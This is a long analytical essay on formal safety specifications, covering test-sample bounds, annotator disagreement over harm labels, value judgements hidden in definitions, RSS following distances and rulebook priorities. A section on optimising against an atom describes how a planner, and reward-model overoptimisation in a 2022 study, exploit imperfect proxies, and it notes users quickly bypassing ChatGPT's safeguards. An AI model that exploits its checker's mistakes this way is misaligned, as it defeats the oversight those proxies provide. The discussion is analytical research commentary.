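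The calculation also assumes that each case is drawn independently from the situations the system will meet. Suppose the 3,000 test conversations about consent come from 30 patients, with 100 conversations each. If the detector's mistakes depend on the patient's accent, it will tend to get all of a patient's conversations right or many of them wrong. The test is then closer to 30 independent cases than 3,000, and the bound rises from 0.1 to about 9.5 per cent. The situations can also change over time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would invalidate the evidence from earlier miles.

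The verdicts used as correct answers can also share an error. If everyone on the panel classifies a confused user's "no" as a refusal, and the detector does too, the test will record no errors, however many cases it includes.

### Optimising against an atom

Random cases are also the wrong test for a system that chooses its own situations. Suppose the atom "harmless" wrongly accepts 0.1 per cent of a robot's possible plans, and the robot compares 3,000 plans and carries out the fastest one that passes. The chance that at least one harmful plan passes is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. If harmful plans are often faster because they skip precautions, the robot will tend to choose one that the atom wrongly accepted, even if it has no wish to deceive anybody.

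This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Dalrymple and colleagues apply it to proxies for harm, which may match people's judgements well in normal situations but stop matching them when a system optimises for the proxy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a large "gold" model instead. They trained smaller proxy models to predict which of two answers from a language model the gold model would prefer. They then optimised the language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

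When they optimised by generating many answers and keeping the one the proxy liked best, the change in the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/2β. Beyond that point, further optimisation makes the answers worse, and by this formula the whole gain is gone at d = α/β. Larger proxies trained on more data delayed the decline. The experiment used a model in place of people, and a score in place of a yes-or-no atom, but the same thing should happen whenever a system searches hard among cases that its proxy judges imperfectly.

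Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve optimisation pressure. Once an agent has kept the probability of harm below a required limit, it has no reason to lower the measured probability further, whereas an agent that maximises a safety score keeps trying to raise it. A limit helps less if the agent is also optimising something that conflicts with it, such as speed, because the fastest permitted plan will often be at the edge of what the atom allows.

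Authors can at least let the planner optimise against the atom and have people judge the plans it selects, rather than testing only on ordinary situations. Hostile users need separate treatment, because they also search for mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

### When the judges disagree

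All of these tests need someone to say what the right answer is. Researchers have found that people disagree a great deal about what is "harmful" or "unsafe", at least when the material is difficult.

The 2023 dataset DICES established this. It contains 350 conversations between adversarial users and a chatbot, and 123 people rated each one for safety. Researchers often summarise agreement with a score that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a score of 0.24 for these safety ratings, compared with 0.44 for a dataset about politeness.

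A successor called DIVE gave the same score of 0.24 for AI-generated images. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, and collected 20 to 30 or more ratings for each of 1,000 prompt-image pairs. The differences between groups were real but small. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black raters compared with White raters, it was 0.57.

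Small average differences can still change individual verdicts. Of the 450 images in the bias category, simulated five-person panels of Black, Latinx and South Asian raters each flagged between 24 and 28 as biased that panels of everybody else would probably have passed. Rastogi and colleagues also found that two automatic classifiers and a group of raters trained in a safety policy often passed biased images that the diverse raters found harmful. A developer who used the trained raters' verdicts as the correct answers would have missed these errors. It is unclear why the trained raters differed, because they were applying a written policy and the researchers had no information about their backgrounds.

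In *PluriHarms*, the most detailed recent study, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the same 150 chatbot prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed on prompts such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved children or crime, explained 27 per cent of the variation in scores. The raters' own traits, including education, politics and experience of online abuse, explained about 2 per cent, or 7 per cent when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact.

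None of these figures measures how often people disagree about ordinary cases. The DICES users were trying to provoke the chatbot, Rastogi and colleagues preferred images on which earlier raters had split, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts. This makes the studies more relevant to testing an atom, because borderline cases are also where rival definitions give different answers.

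### Noise, ambiguity and values

Suppose 60 per cent of a panel says that a user consented and 40 per cent says that she didn't. This split could arise because everyone has a firm view, or because each person is unsure and in effect answers at random, saying "yes" with probability 0.6. If the author asks the same people again a month later, those with firm views will nearly all repeat their answers, while those who answer at random will do so only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time.

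In both DICES and PluriHarms, each person rated each item once, so the data can't support this comparison. Indirect evidence suggests that much of the disagreement is stable. Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted ratings better when adapted to the individual rater. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that a rater's individual behaviour or moral values predict safety labels better than broad demographic groups do. A panel balanced by age, gender and ethnicity may therefore miss the disagreement that matters most.

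Even stable answers may come from a misunderstanding. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish mistakes about the task, ambiguity in the policy, and differences in values. Their method first marks which of several hundred concepts, such as a mention of weapons or a model changing the subject, occur in each text. It then learns a short list of rules for each rater, of the form "unsafe if these concepts occur together". Comparing a rater's list with one learned from expert labels shows where they differ.

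Applied to DICES, the method turned up all three kinds of disagreement:

- Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because the *user* had said something harmful, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The instructions did not settle whether that was an adequate response.
- Millennials were more likely than older raters to call it unsafe when a chatbot met a flat-Earth believer with friendly remarks about nature and then a question about Mount Everest.

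The raters who misread the task in the same way made correlated errors, which adding more such raters would not have averaged out. But the learned rules are uncertain. Oesterling and colleagues validated the method mainly on language models acting as raters, where the rules reproduced 71 to 83 per cent of the labels. Each human rater in DICES supplied only 350 labels, so some of the rules learned from people may be coincidences, and it would be sensible to check each one with the rater.

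The three kinds of disagreement need different fixes. If raters misread the task, the author should rewrite the instructions and collect the labels again. If the definition is ambiguous, the author should add the missing condition, such as whether changing the subject counts as a safe reply. If people understand the definition and still disagree, more testing won't help, and the people who deliberate about what the atom should mean should settle it. Oesterling and colleagues admit that ambiguity is often hard to separate from disagreement over values, because clarifying a policy usually means favoring one side's view.

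This also limits what an error rate can mean. In the same study, pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to between 10 and 20 per cent of texts about drugs and weapons. An error rate of 0.1 per cent for an atom means little if using a different judge would change that many of the verdicts it was tested against. It is better to report agreed and contested cases separately. Suppose an author tests a definition of consent on 3,000 random cases, and at least 95 per cent of the panel agrees on 2,700 of them. If the definition makes no mistakes on those, its error rate on agreed cases is below about 0.11 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For the other 300, the author can report only how the definition classifies each case and which panel members disagree.

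## How value judgements become hidden in atoms

When a panel splits over whether a patient consented, somebody still has to pick a definition before a hospital can use the word in a rule. From then on the rule contains only "consented", and its readers can't tell that anyone disagreed. If an engineer later proves that a robot obeys the rule, one side's view of consent can look like part of a mathematical result. As an argument, the worry has four steps:

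1. Some atoms, such as "harm" and "safe", both describe a situation and judge it.
2. To make such an atom computable, someone has to make choices that the description doesn't settle.
3. People who use the finished specification see the atom's name and the proof, but not those choices.
4. A valid proof can therefore lend authority to a contested judgement.

The argument holds up fairly well. Its third step is the weakest because it depends on how people publish their atoms, which they can change.

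### Words that describe and judge

Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call words like "courageous", "kind" and "cruel" *thick*. Calling a man cruel both describes how he treats others and condemns it. "Good" and "right" are thin, since they approve of an action without describing it. "Harm" is thick, and so is "consent", because saying that a patient consented implies that the surgeon didn't wrong her by operating. Hilary Putnam used thick concepts to argue that facts and values can't be fully separated. If he was right, an engineer can't define "harm" in purely factual terms and leave the value judgement to someone else.

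Opponents reply that the description in "cruel" can easily be separated from the negative attitude, so someone without the attitude can still learn which acts other people call cruel. Williams doubted that such an outsider could apply the word to new cases, which a specification also has to cover, without grasping why its users care about it.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel argued in 1961 that science could *estimate* without *appraising*. A doctor estimates when she judges how far a patient's blood fits a given standard of anaemia, and appraises when she endorses the standard itself. Alexandrova replies in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* that many findings are *mixed claims*, which are empirical claims about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. One example is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being".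 Psychologists measure well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, as satisfaction with life, or as good functioning, and choosing between these measures requires a view about what is good for people. "This controller keeps the probability of harm below one in a million" is mixed in the same way.

A follower of Nagel can make the finding conditional: *if* well-being means life satisfaction, then people with long commutes have less of it. Alexandrova objects that this only moves the value judgement to the choice of which meanings to investigate. Leaving that choice to philosophers or politicians would also make no use of what scientists know. Developmental psychologists, for example, consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know what institutions do to orphans. Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, answers that whoever chooses the definitions can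 consult the scientists. If the definitions stay explicit, the truth of the conclusions doesn't depend on anyone endorsing the values behind them.

Peters's answer fits formal verification even better than it fits psychology. A certificate already shows only that the system stays within the limit given a particular world model and a particular meaning of "harm", so two people who disagree about ethics can both check it and get the same result.

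But the conditional helps only while people remember the condition. Peters discusses two dangers that Alexandrova identified. *Inattention* means presenting a finding without the value judgements it depends on. *Imposition* means building in a view that the people concerned have good reason to reject. Explicit definitions protect against inattention but do little against imposition, such as when a hospital uses a definition of consent that a patient has good reason to reject.

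A more drastic proposal is to remove the value judgement by treating the word as a technical term. Alexandrova mentions this idea in an interview, 3:16's *On the Science of Wellbeing*, where she calls value-neutral concepts hopeless for medicine and the social sciences. For atoms, this would mean replacing meaningful names with labels like G0034, as McDermott once suggested. The proof would still hold, but regulators would no longer have any reason to demand it, since they ask for limits on harm because harm is bad.

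### What the description leaves open

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes the second step in social science terms. A *construct* is the thing a researcher wants to measure, and its *operationalization* is the method of inferring it from things she can observe. Even measuring height involves choices, such as whether to include hair and shoes, and whether standing height is the right measure for someone who uses a wheelchair.

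Some choices about what a model predicts cause harm. American healthcare providers use models to pick patients for programmes that offer extra care to the people with the greatest needs, but many of these models predict costs instead of needs. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. Only 18 per cent of the patients selected by one model were Black.

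The problem with care costs was largely an ordinary measurement error, which better statistics could fix without any debate about values. Everyone accepted that the programmes were for people in need, and cost was a bad proxy for need. Social scientists test for such mistakes by checking *construct validity*. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it, including whether a measure covers the whole construct, whether it accidentally tracks something else, such as race, and whether it predicts related facts. Researchers exposed the problem with care costs by comparing patients' predicted costs with their actual health.

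The tests can mislead if the measure they compare against has the same flaw. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree well with those of other tools that use arrests, even though the police miss some offenders and arrest some innocent people.

Validity tests also need a shared idea of the construct to compare the measure with, and for fairness there isn't one. Journalists at ProPublica called COMPAS unfair because its error rates differed between racial groups. Its maker, Northpointe, called it fair because it was equally accurate for each group. An invented example shows how both can be right:

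| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Reoffenders the tool misses | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Others flagged by mistake | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as someone in group B who will not reoffend. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no useful tool that ever raises a false alarm can equalise all three percentages.

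Mathematicians can prove that the definitions of fairness conflict, but not which one to use. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) calls the failure to see this the *formalism trap*. The right choice depends on the setting. A false alarm in a criminal court can keep someone in jail, while one in a hiring process may lead to an extra interview for the employer.

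Selbst and colleagues doubt that any formula could capture fairness completely, for three reasons. Fairness is partly *procedural*, because firing a person for her race is illegal, while firing her for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is the same. It is *contextual*, because which distinctions count as wrongful depends on a society's history. It is also *contestable*, because courts, legislatures and campaigners keep changing what the law and social norms require, and they write that to fix one definition in code "is to pick sides".

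A specification language can partly address the first point. It can describe histories as well as outcomes, so an author could add an atom for "dismissed because of race". But someone would then have to define "because of", and two courts might define it differently.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that people can debate operationalization as a technical matter if they agree on what they want to measure. When they disagree about what fairness is, they are arguing about values and should do so openly, because putting the argument into mathematics shuts out many of the people it affects.

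### Where the choices sit

An author can make a value judgement in at least five parts of an atom:

| Part | Example | What somebody decided |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The ALMI care robot treats assent as a stand-in for autonomy | That autonomy is mainly about a "yes" or "no" at the time |
| Threshold | An American regulator compares hiring rates between groups against an 80 per cent line | How much inequality calls for an explanation |
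| Baseline | A definition of harm needs a default | What a person is entitled to expect |
| Vocabulary | ALMI at first had no atom for an unresponsive user | That silence and refusal can get the same treatment |
| Labels | A detector learns from people's verdicts | Whose verdicts count |

Self-driving cars offer good examples because their engineers have had to write such definitions down. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the company nuTonomy used for its cars. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it violates the rule. One illustrative rule, "Minimizing harm", uses the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies as its score. This proxy is sensible and makes the car slow down before an unavoidable crash, but it also treats a child and an adult alike if they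 absorb the same energy. If the score adds up energy across people, one severe injury can count the same as several mild ones.

Even a speed limit leaves room for judgement, because an atom named "obeys the speed limit" could score violations in different ways. Censi and colleagues give three for a limit of 45 km/h: one point for any violation, the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. Suppose one car drives at 50 km/h for ten seconds and another at 90 km/h for two seconds. Under the first method, they score equally. Under the second, the slower car is worse, by 10 to 2. Under the third, the faster car is worse, by 90 to 50.

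Labels are harder to inspect than numbers. Calinescu and colleagues train ALMI on examples of falls with and without the user's assent, so whoever labels a mumbled reply decides how the robot will interpret the next one. Raters who disagree about what is unsafe would train different detectors. Censi and colleagues suggest learning from data how much room a car should leave around obstacles, so that the car adapts to the local driving culture. Local drivers then set the standard, without input from the cyclists they pass too closely.

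Missing atoms are the hardest to notice. A reader can see a threshold of 80 per cent and question it, but she would have to think of a missing atom herself before she could ask about it.

### A safe following distance

"Safe distance" is a thick term that engineers have turned into a formula. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, presented Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the car-technology company Mobileye. RSS aims to guarantee that a car never *causes* an accident. Guaranteeing that it is never in one is impossible, because other cars can box it in on a motorway and then hit it. RSS formalizes the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues openly call this an "interpretation" of the law.

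One car follows another along a single lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may even be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes. The gap is safe if the cars don't collide even then. The smallest safe gap is

d = max{0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)}

where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The other three symbols are assumptions about acceleration and braking. The rear car accelerates by at most a while it is responding, and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

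Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, a = 2 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The result depends heavily on b:

- With b = 4 m/s², d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.
- With b = 6 m/s², d = 20 + 1 + 40.3 − 25 = 36.3 metres.

The proof has the same form in both cases. The front car brakes harder, so once the two cars reach the same speed, it becomes the slower one and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula ensures that some gap remains at the end. An induction then covers the whole journey. No collision can happen while the gap is safe, and whenever it becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond as described, which prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The argument requires b to be smaller than B, and both 4 and 6 are smaller than 8. *Slow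 Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification study of RSS, also uses symbols for the response time and accelerations in its safety conditions, so its theorems aren't tied to particular numbers.

The choice between 4 and 6 is partly factual, since engineers can measure how hard a car brakes. If they assume 6 and a wet road allows only 4, the gap of 36.3 metres is too short. In the worst case, the rear car hits the stationary car in front at 12.7 m/s, or about 46 km/h.

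Choosing b also involves weighing people's interests. If each car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,170 cars an hour with b = 4 and 1,740 with b = 6. The higher b shortens queues but commits the car to harsher emergency braking, which is worse for a frail passenger and for a driver close behind. Braking tests cannot determine how to weigh one group's discomfort against another's delay.

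B involves a similar trade-off. A larger B covers more of the ways the front car might brake, but makes the rear car keep a longer distance. If B were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. With b = 4, it would then keep 81.5 metres away, too far for normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss this trade-off and argue that regulators should set these numbers, with different values for different cars and road conditions.

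### What a reader of the proof sees

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues disclosed the numbers behind their braking assumptions, but later accounts of their work can still leave them out. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a forum post that defends provable safety, uses RSS as its main example. The post lists many conditions for the guarantee, including correct sensor data, law-abiding road users and no meteors, and concludes that a car which meets them is "safe in a very strong sense". It links to the formal paper but doesn't mention the braking assumptions.

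A driver can violate those assumptions without breaking the law, for example by braking at 10 m/s² to avoid a child. If the car behind has kept a gap of 56.5 metres, calculated with b = 4 and B = 8, it can still hit the driver's car at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) in the worst case, even though its sensors worked and it did everything the model required.

Compositional languages make such omissions more likely because authors are supposed to reuse an atom without rereading its definition. Selbst and colleagues call a related mistake the *portability trap*, in which people take a definition that suits one setting and use it in another where its assumptions fail. A "safe distance" that suits taxis on dry roads could end up in the specification for a bus with standing passengers.

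The evidence that proofs lend authority to value judgements is less direct. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova criticises a similar effect in psychology, where researchers turn the question of what well-being is into a technical one by checking questionnaires mostly against other questionnaires and observable behaviour, and excluding philosophical arguments as unscientific. Jacobs and Wallach describe American school districts that rate teachers with a statistical model of pupils' test scores. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A colleague's opinion that changed this much would have had little influence. But people may be more careful with proofs than with scores. To test whether proofs have this effect, researchers could ask two groups whether 36.3 metres is a safe gap and show only one group the theorem.

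Defenders of formal specifications have a good reply to the whole argument. Every car that follows another keeps some distance, and that distance is some answer to the question. If engineers train a neural network on human driving, the answer is spread over its weights, and nobody chose it or can point to it. Outsiders can measure the gaps the car keeps, but they won't find a value of b to dispute. With RSS, a regulator who objects to setting b at 6 can demand 4, and engineers can recheck the design. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that explicit specifications make democratic oversight easier because regulators and the public can challenge the assumptions. Reward functions learned from human preferences, by contrast, are usually not interpretable.

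This reply is right about following distances. A formal specification should be compared with the other ways of building the car, which all embody values too. A named atom with a version number exposes those values better than most of the alternatives do. This advantage shrinks when a trained model defines the atom. The survey by Dalrymple and colleagues includes specifications of this kind, which use logic at the top level and neural networks to link human concepts to the physical world. An atom like "the user is distressed" would probably work this way, so its value judgements would again be hidden in the weights, even though its name looks as precise as "safe distance".

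### Three remedies tried on the car

A *substitution test* replaces a definition with a rival and counts the verdicts that change. Suppose an author has 1,000 recorded moments in which one car follows another at 20 m/s, with gaps spread evenly between 20 and 100 metres. The formula classifies about 456 of the gaps as unsafe with b = 4, and about 204 with b = 6. Roughly a quarter of the verdicts change, all from unsafe to safe, a result that a city council could understand without reading the formula.

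The rival can also have a different form. Driving instructors teach a two-second rule, under which a car should reach any point on the road at least two seconds after the car in front. With the other assumptions unchanged, the minimum gaps are:

| Speed of both cars | RSS, b = 4 | RSS, b = 6 | Two-second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 22.8 m | 16.8 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s | 56.5 m | 36.3 m | 40 m |
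| 30 m/s | 102.8 m | 60.1 m | 60 m |

With b = 6, the formula with a proof and the rule of thumb nearly agree. The two versions of the formula differ from each other far more, by 43 metres at the highest speed. Someone who asked only whether the car used RSS would have missed the choice between those versions, which mattered most.

The count depends on the sample. No verdicts would change on an empty road, and all of them would change in traffic where every gap was 45 metres, so an author should publish the cases along with the count. The test also requires somebody to have thought of a rival. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose new specifications and find cases where two candidates differ, which would help with both problems.

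*Sensitivity analysis* changes one assumption at a time and measures the effect. Starting from the gap of 56.5 metres, an increase of 10 per cent in each assumption has these effects:

| Assumption | Change | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Response time, ρ | 1 to 1.1 s | +3.3 m |
| Rear car's acceleration, a | 2 to 2.2 m/s² | +1.2 m |
| Rear car's minimum braking, b | 4 to 4.4 m/s² | −5.5 m |
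| Front car's maximum braking, B | 8 to 8.8 m/s² | +2.3 m |

A public meeting with an hour to discuss the formula should spend most of that time on b. Changing every assumption by the same percentage can mislead, though, because engineers may know the response time almost exactly, while B depends on every other car on the road. It would be better to vary each assumption over the range that informed people defend.

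Neither calculation explains why anyone chose 6. For that, the atom needs a record of who chose what and why. An invented entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Atom | safeDistance, version 2 |
| Change | b raised from 4 to 6 m/s² |
| Factual claim | The cars braked at 6 m/s² or more in all 500 tests on dry roads |
| Value judgement | Shorter queues justify harsher emergency braking |
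| Decided by | The city's transport authority |
| Objections | A group for older passengers wanted to keep 4 |

A critical reader can see from this that the tests covered only dry roads, although the atom may also apply in the rain. She can work out that 500 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.6 per cent. She also knows who objected and whom to ask. Keeping the factual claim separate from the value judgement matters most, because new tests could overturn only the factual claim.

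The record also has gaps, because the people who write it can list only the choices they noticed. For example, the formula ignores the type of vehicle ahead, so it gives a motorcyclist no more room than a lorry, and perhaps nobody asked whether it should give more. A substitution test could expose this, but only if someone proposed a rival formula with a term for vehicle type.

Alexandrova proposes three rules for mixed claims. Scientists should find the value judgements in their methods, check whether their results survive disagreement about those judgements, and consult the relevant parties. The first two rules correspond to the records and tests above. The third addresses the imposition of values on people, which could happen even with a perfect record. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she argues that the legitimacy of the science depends on making value judgements openly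 and including the relevant parties, rather than on finding the one correct account of well-being. By that standard, the older passengers should have taken part in the decision as well as being mentioned in the record.

### Values in the order of the rules

The operators in a specification have fixed meanings, but choosing between them can also be a value judgement. Censi and colleagues define a *rulebook* as a set of rules with an order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a rule with higher priority.

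In one test, a car had to pass a stationary vehicle under two rulebooks. Both contained the same four rules, with the same names, definitions and detectors, but ranked them in different orders. Getting past the obstacle came first in both, and keeping the path short came last. When leaving enough room ranked above staying in the lane, the car crosses the lane line and gave the vehicle a wide berth. When staying in the lane ranked higher, the car kept to its lane and passed close to the vehicle.

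A complete ranking also rules out compromise, since even the smallest gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on all the lower ones. If leaving enough room ranks first, the car will cross the line even when it is only a centimetre short of enough room. Trading the two off would require a different operator, such as a weighted sum, and someone would have to choose the weights.

In another experiment by Censi and colleagues, the order of the rules affects how badly people might get hurt. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres in front of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, which can't stop in time. One is coming the wrong way down the car's own lane, and the other is in the opposite lane, where it belongs. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more time to slow down. If collisions that are the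 car's own fault rank above those that others cause, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle going the wrong way, at a higher speed. They say that this second ranking captures the idea behind RSS. A company worried about lawsuits might prefer it, while the people in the vehicles might prefer the slower crash.

Censi and colleagues estimate that fully covering the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. They put human safety first and consider the order of the other eleven groups, which can be arranged in about 40 million ways, open to discussion. They think national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. A substitution test could help people prepare for that debate. Swapping each neighbouring pair among the eleven groups takes only ten reruns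 of the planner, and each rerun would show whether the order of that pair changes how the car drives.

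## Whether the authoring bottleneck can be avoided

Testing rival definitions, recording objections and consulting the people affected all improve an atom, but they take time. Engineers would like to skip most of this work. One argument concludes that they can't:

1. The meaning of every specification depends on the meanings of its atoms.
2. A specification of safety in general needs atoms that contain value judgements, such as "harm".
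3. No finite definition of such an atom gives the right verdict in every future case.
4. People therefore have to keep making judgements about atoms, and this work limits what anyone can verify.

The first premise follows from compositionality. The second is plausible for a household robot or a general-purpose assistant, though a power grid engineer can write about blackouts instead. The third is the boldest, and its main support comes from the philosophy of language.

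### Open texture

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most words for things in the world have an *open texture*, meaning that nobody can write a definition that anticipates every case. He imagined a creature that seems to be a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The word "cat" causes no trouble in daily life, but nothing in its meaning determines whether this creature is one. Open texture is different from the vagueness of a word like "heap", where people already hesitate over ordinary piles of sand and fixing a number of grains would end the hesitation.

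The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules. A bylaw that forbids vehicles in a park clearly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes an electric toy car. Hart explained that the council couldn't foresee every object people might bring, and that because it never thought about toy cars, it never decided whether quiet mattered more than the children's fun. Somebody has to decide that when a toy car turns up. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working army truck that veterans want to mount in the park as a memorial. Everyone agrees that the truck is a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the bylaw should exclude it, so even a perfect definition of "vehicle" would not settle the case.

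"Consent" has an open texture too. Suppose a hospital defines it as "the patient was told the risks and replied yes". Then a patient lets an AI agent handle her messages, and the agent receives the explanation and replies "yes". The hospital's formula returns true or false, as it does for every input, even though nobody decided what it should return in this case. Writing the definition in logic therefore doesn't remove the open texture.

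The third premise holds for words that people apply to an open-ended world for purposes they haven't fully worked out, such as "harm" and "consent". It doesn't hold for every atom. The rules of chess define "checkmate" for every possible position, and an author whose domain has only ten kinds of outcome can classify all ten.

The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support, because work that never ends may still take little effort each day. Suppose 1,000 robots each use the atom "consent" 100 times a day. If one use in 100,000 raises a question that the definition doesn't settle, a committee has to decide one new case a day. If the rate is one in 100, it has to decide 1,000. Courts have handled a steady flow of new cases for centuries. The robots would also have to recognise when the definition doesn't settle a case, which may be harder than deciding the case.

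### Young's impossibility argument

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, tries to turn the third premise into a theorem. The argument uses two quantities from information theory, both measured in bits. The *entropy* H(O) is the uncertainty about O before anyone looks. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The *mutual information* I(O; I) is the amount of that uncertainty that disappears once someone knows I. Here O is the true classification of states as harmful or harmless, and I is the information in the specification. For any specification with an external ground truth, Young claims that

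I(O; I) < H(O)

so the specification always leaves some uncertainty about harm.

The proof sketch is by contradiction. A perfect match would require I(O; I) = H(O), which would mean that I fully determines O. But O is external to the specification, so it contains information that is not in I, and a perfect match is therefore impossible.

The first step assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. Suppose a coin lands in one room and a clerk in another writes the result on a card. The coin is external to the card, but the card matches it exactly, and both sides of the inequality equal 1 bit. The same can be true of harm. If a panel labels ten kinds of outcome and an author copies the labels into a table, the panel's verdicts are external to the table, but the table contains all of them. A map can't contain everything about the territory, as Young points out in comparing a specification to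 one, but it can still show correctly which side of the river every town is on. Classifying harm likewise requires only one such fact about each state.

The strict inequality also fails if nothing in the domain is harmful. H(O) is then zero, and mutual information can't be negative.

An extra premise repairs the argument. Take O as the right verdict on a randomly chosen case and I as the specification's verdict. Let E be everything its authors know or can find out when they write it. A specification can reflect O only through E, so by a standard result called the data processing inequality,

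I(O; I) ≤ I(O; E) = H(O) − H(O | E)

where H(O | E) is the uncertainty that remains given E. If this is above zero, Young's inequality follows. The missing premise is therefore that some verdicts depend on things the authors can't yet know. Open texture is a good reason to believe this about "harm", since some of the relevant decisions lie in the future. But then open texture does most of the work, and the theorem adds only a way to measure the gap.

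The gap can be very small. If the evidence settles 999 cases in 1,000 and the last has two equally likely answers, H(O | E) is 0.001 bits per case. Young accepts that the framework gives little guidance on how large the gap is for different concepts, and suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones.

The size of the gap doesn't measure danger either. Young proposes I(O; I)/H(O) as a "safety-capability ratio", with higher values for better-aligned systems. A specification that labels every harmful state "safe" and every safe state "harmful" would score 1, the maximum, because anyone who knew its labels could work out the right ones. One that labels everything "harmful" would score 0, although a machine that obeyed it would never take a harmful action. A proof checker has the same limitation, because it can't detect that someone has swapped "harm" and "benefit".

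Young also offers a test. If people's disagreement about 1,000 triage cases amounts to 0.8 bits and a system's predictions capture only 0.4 bits of it, the system is imperfect. This result would be useful, but it would show only that one system falls short. Disagreement is also a poor estimate of H(O). If everyone agrees on which half of the cases are harmful, disagreement is zero but H(O) is 1 bit.

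### Levels of specification

An author who can't capture "harm" completely may still be able to write something useful. Dalrymple and colleagues arrange the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system |
| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize |
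| 4 | Logic at the top, with neural networks linking some human concepts to the physical world |
| 5 | Compositional specifications whose parts AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties, which take great effort to formalize |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context |

The third premise of the inescapability argument rules out level 7, at least for an open-ended world, but not the other levels. Five replies to the argument fall between levels 3 and 6. Narrow specifications and cautious ones belong mostly at level 3, learned predicates at level 4, and AI drafts at level 5. Shared libraries are a way to make level 5 or 6 practical. The levels don't rank the replies by how likely they are to work.

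### Narrow specifications

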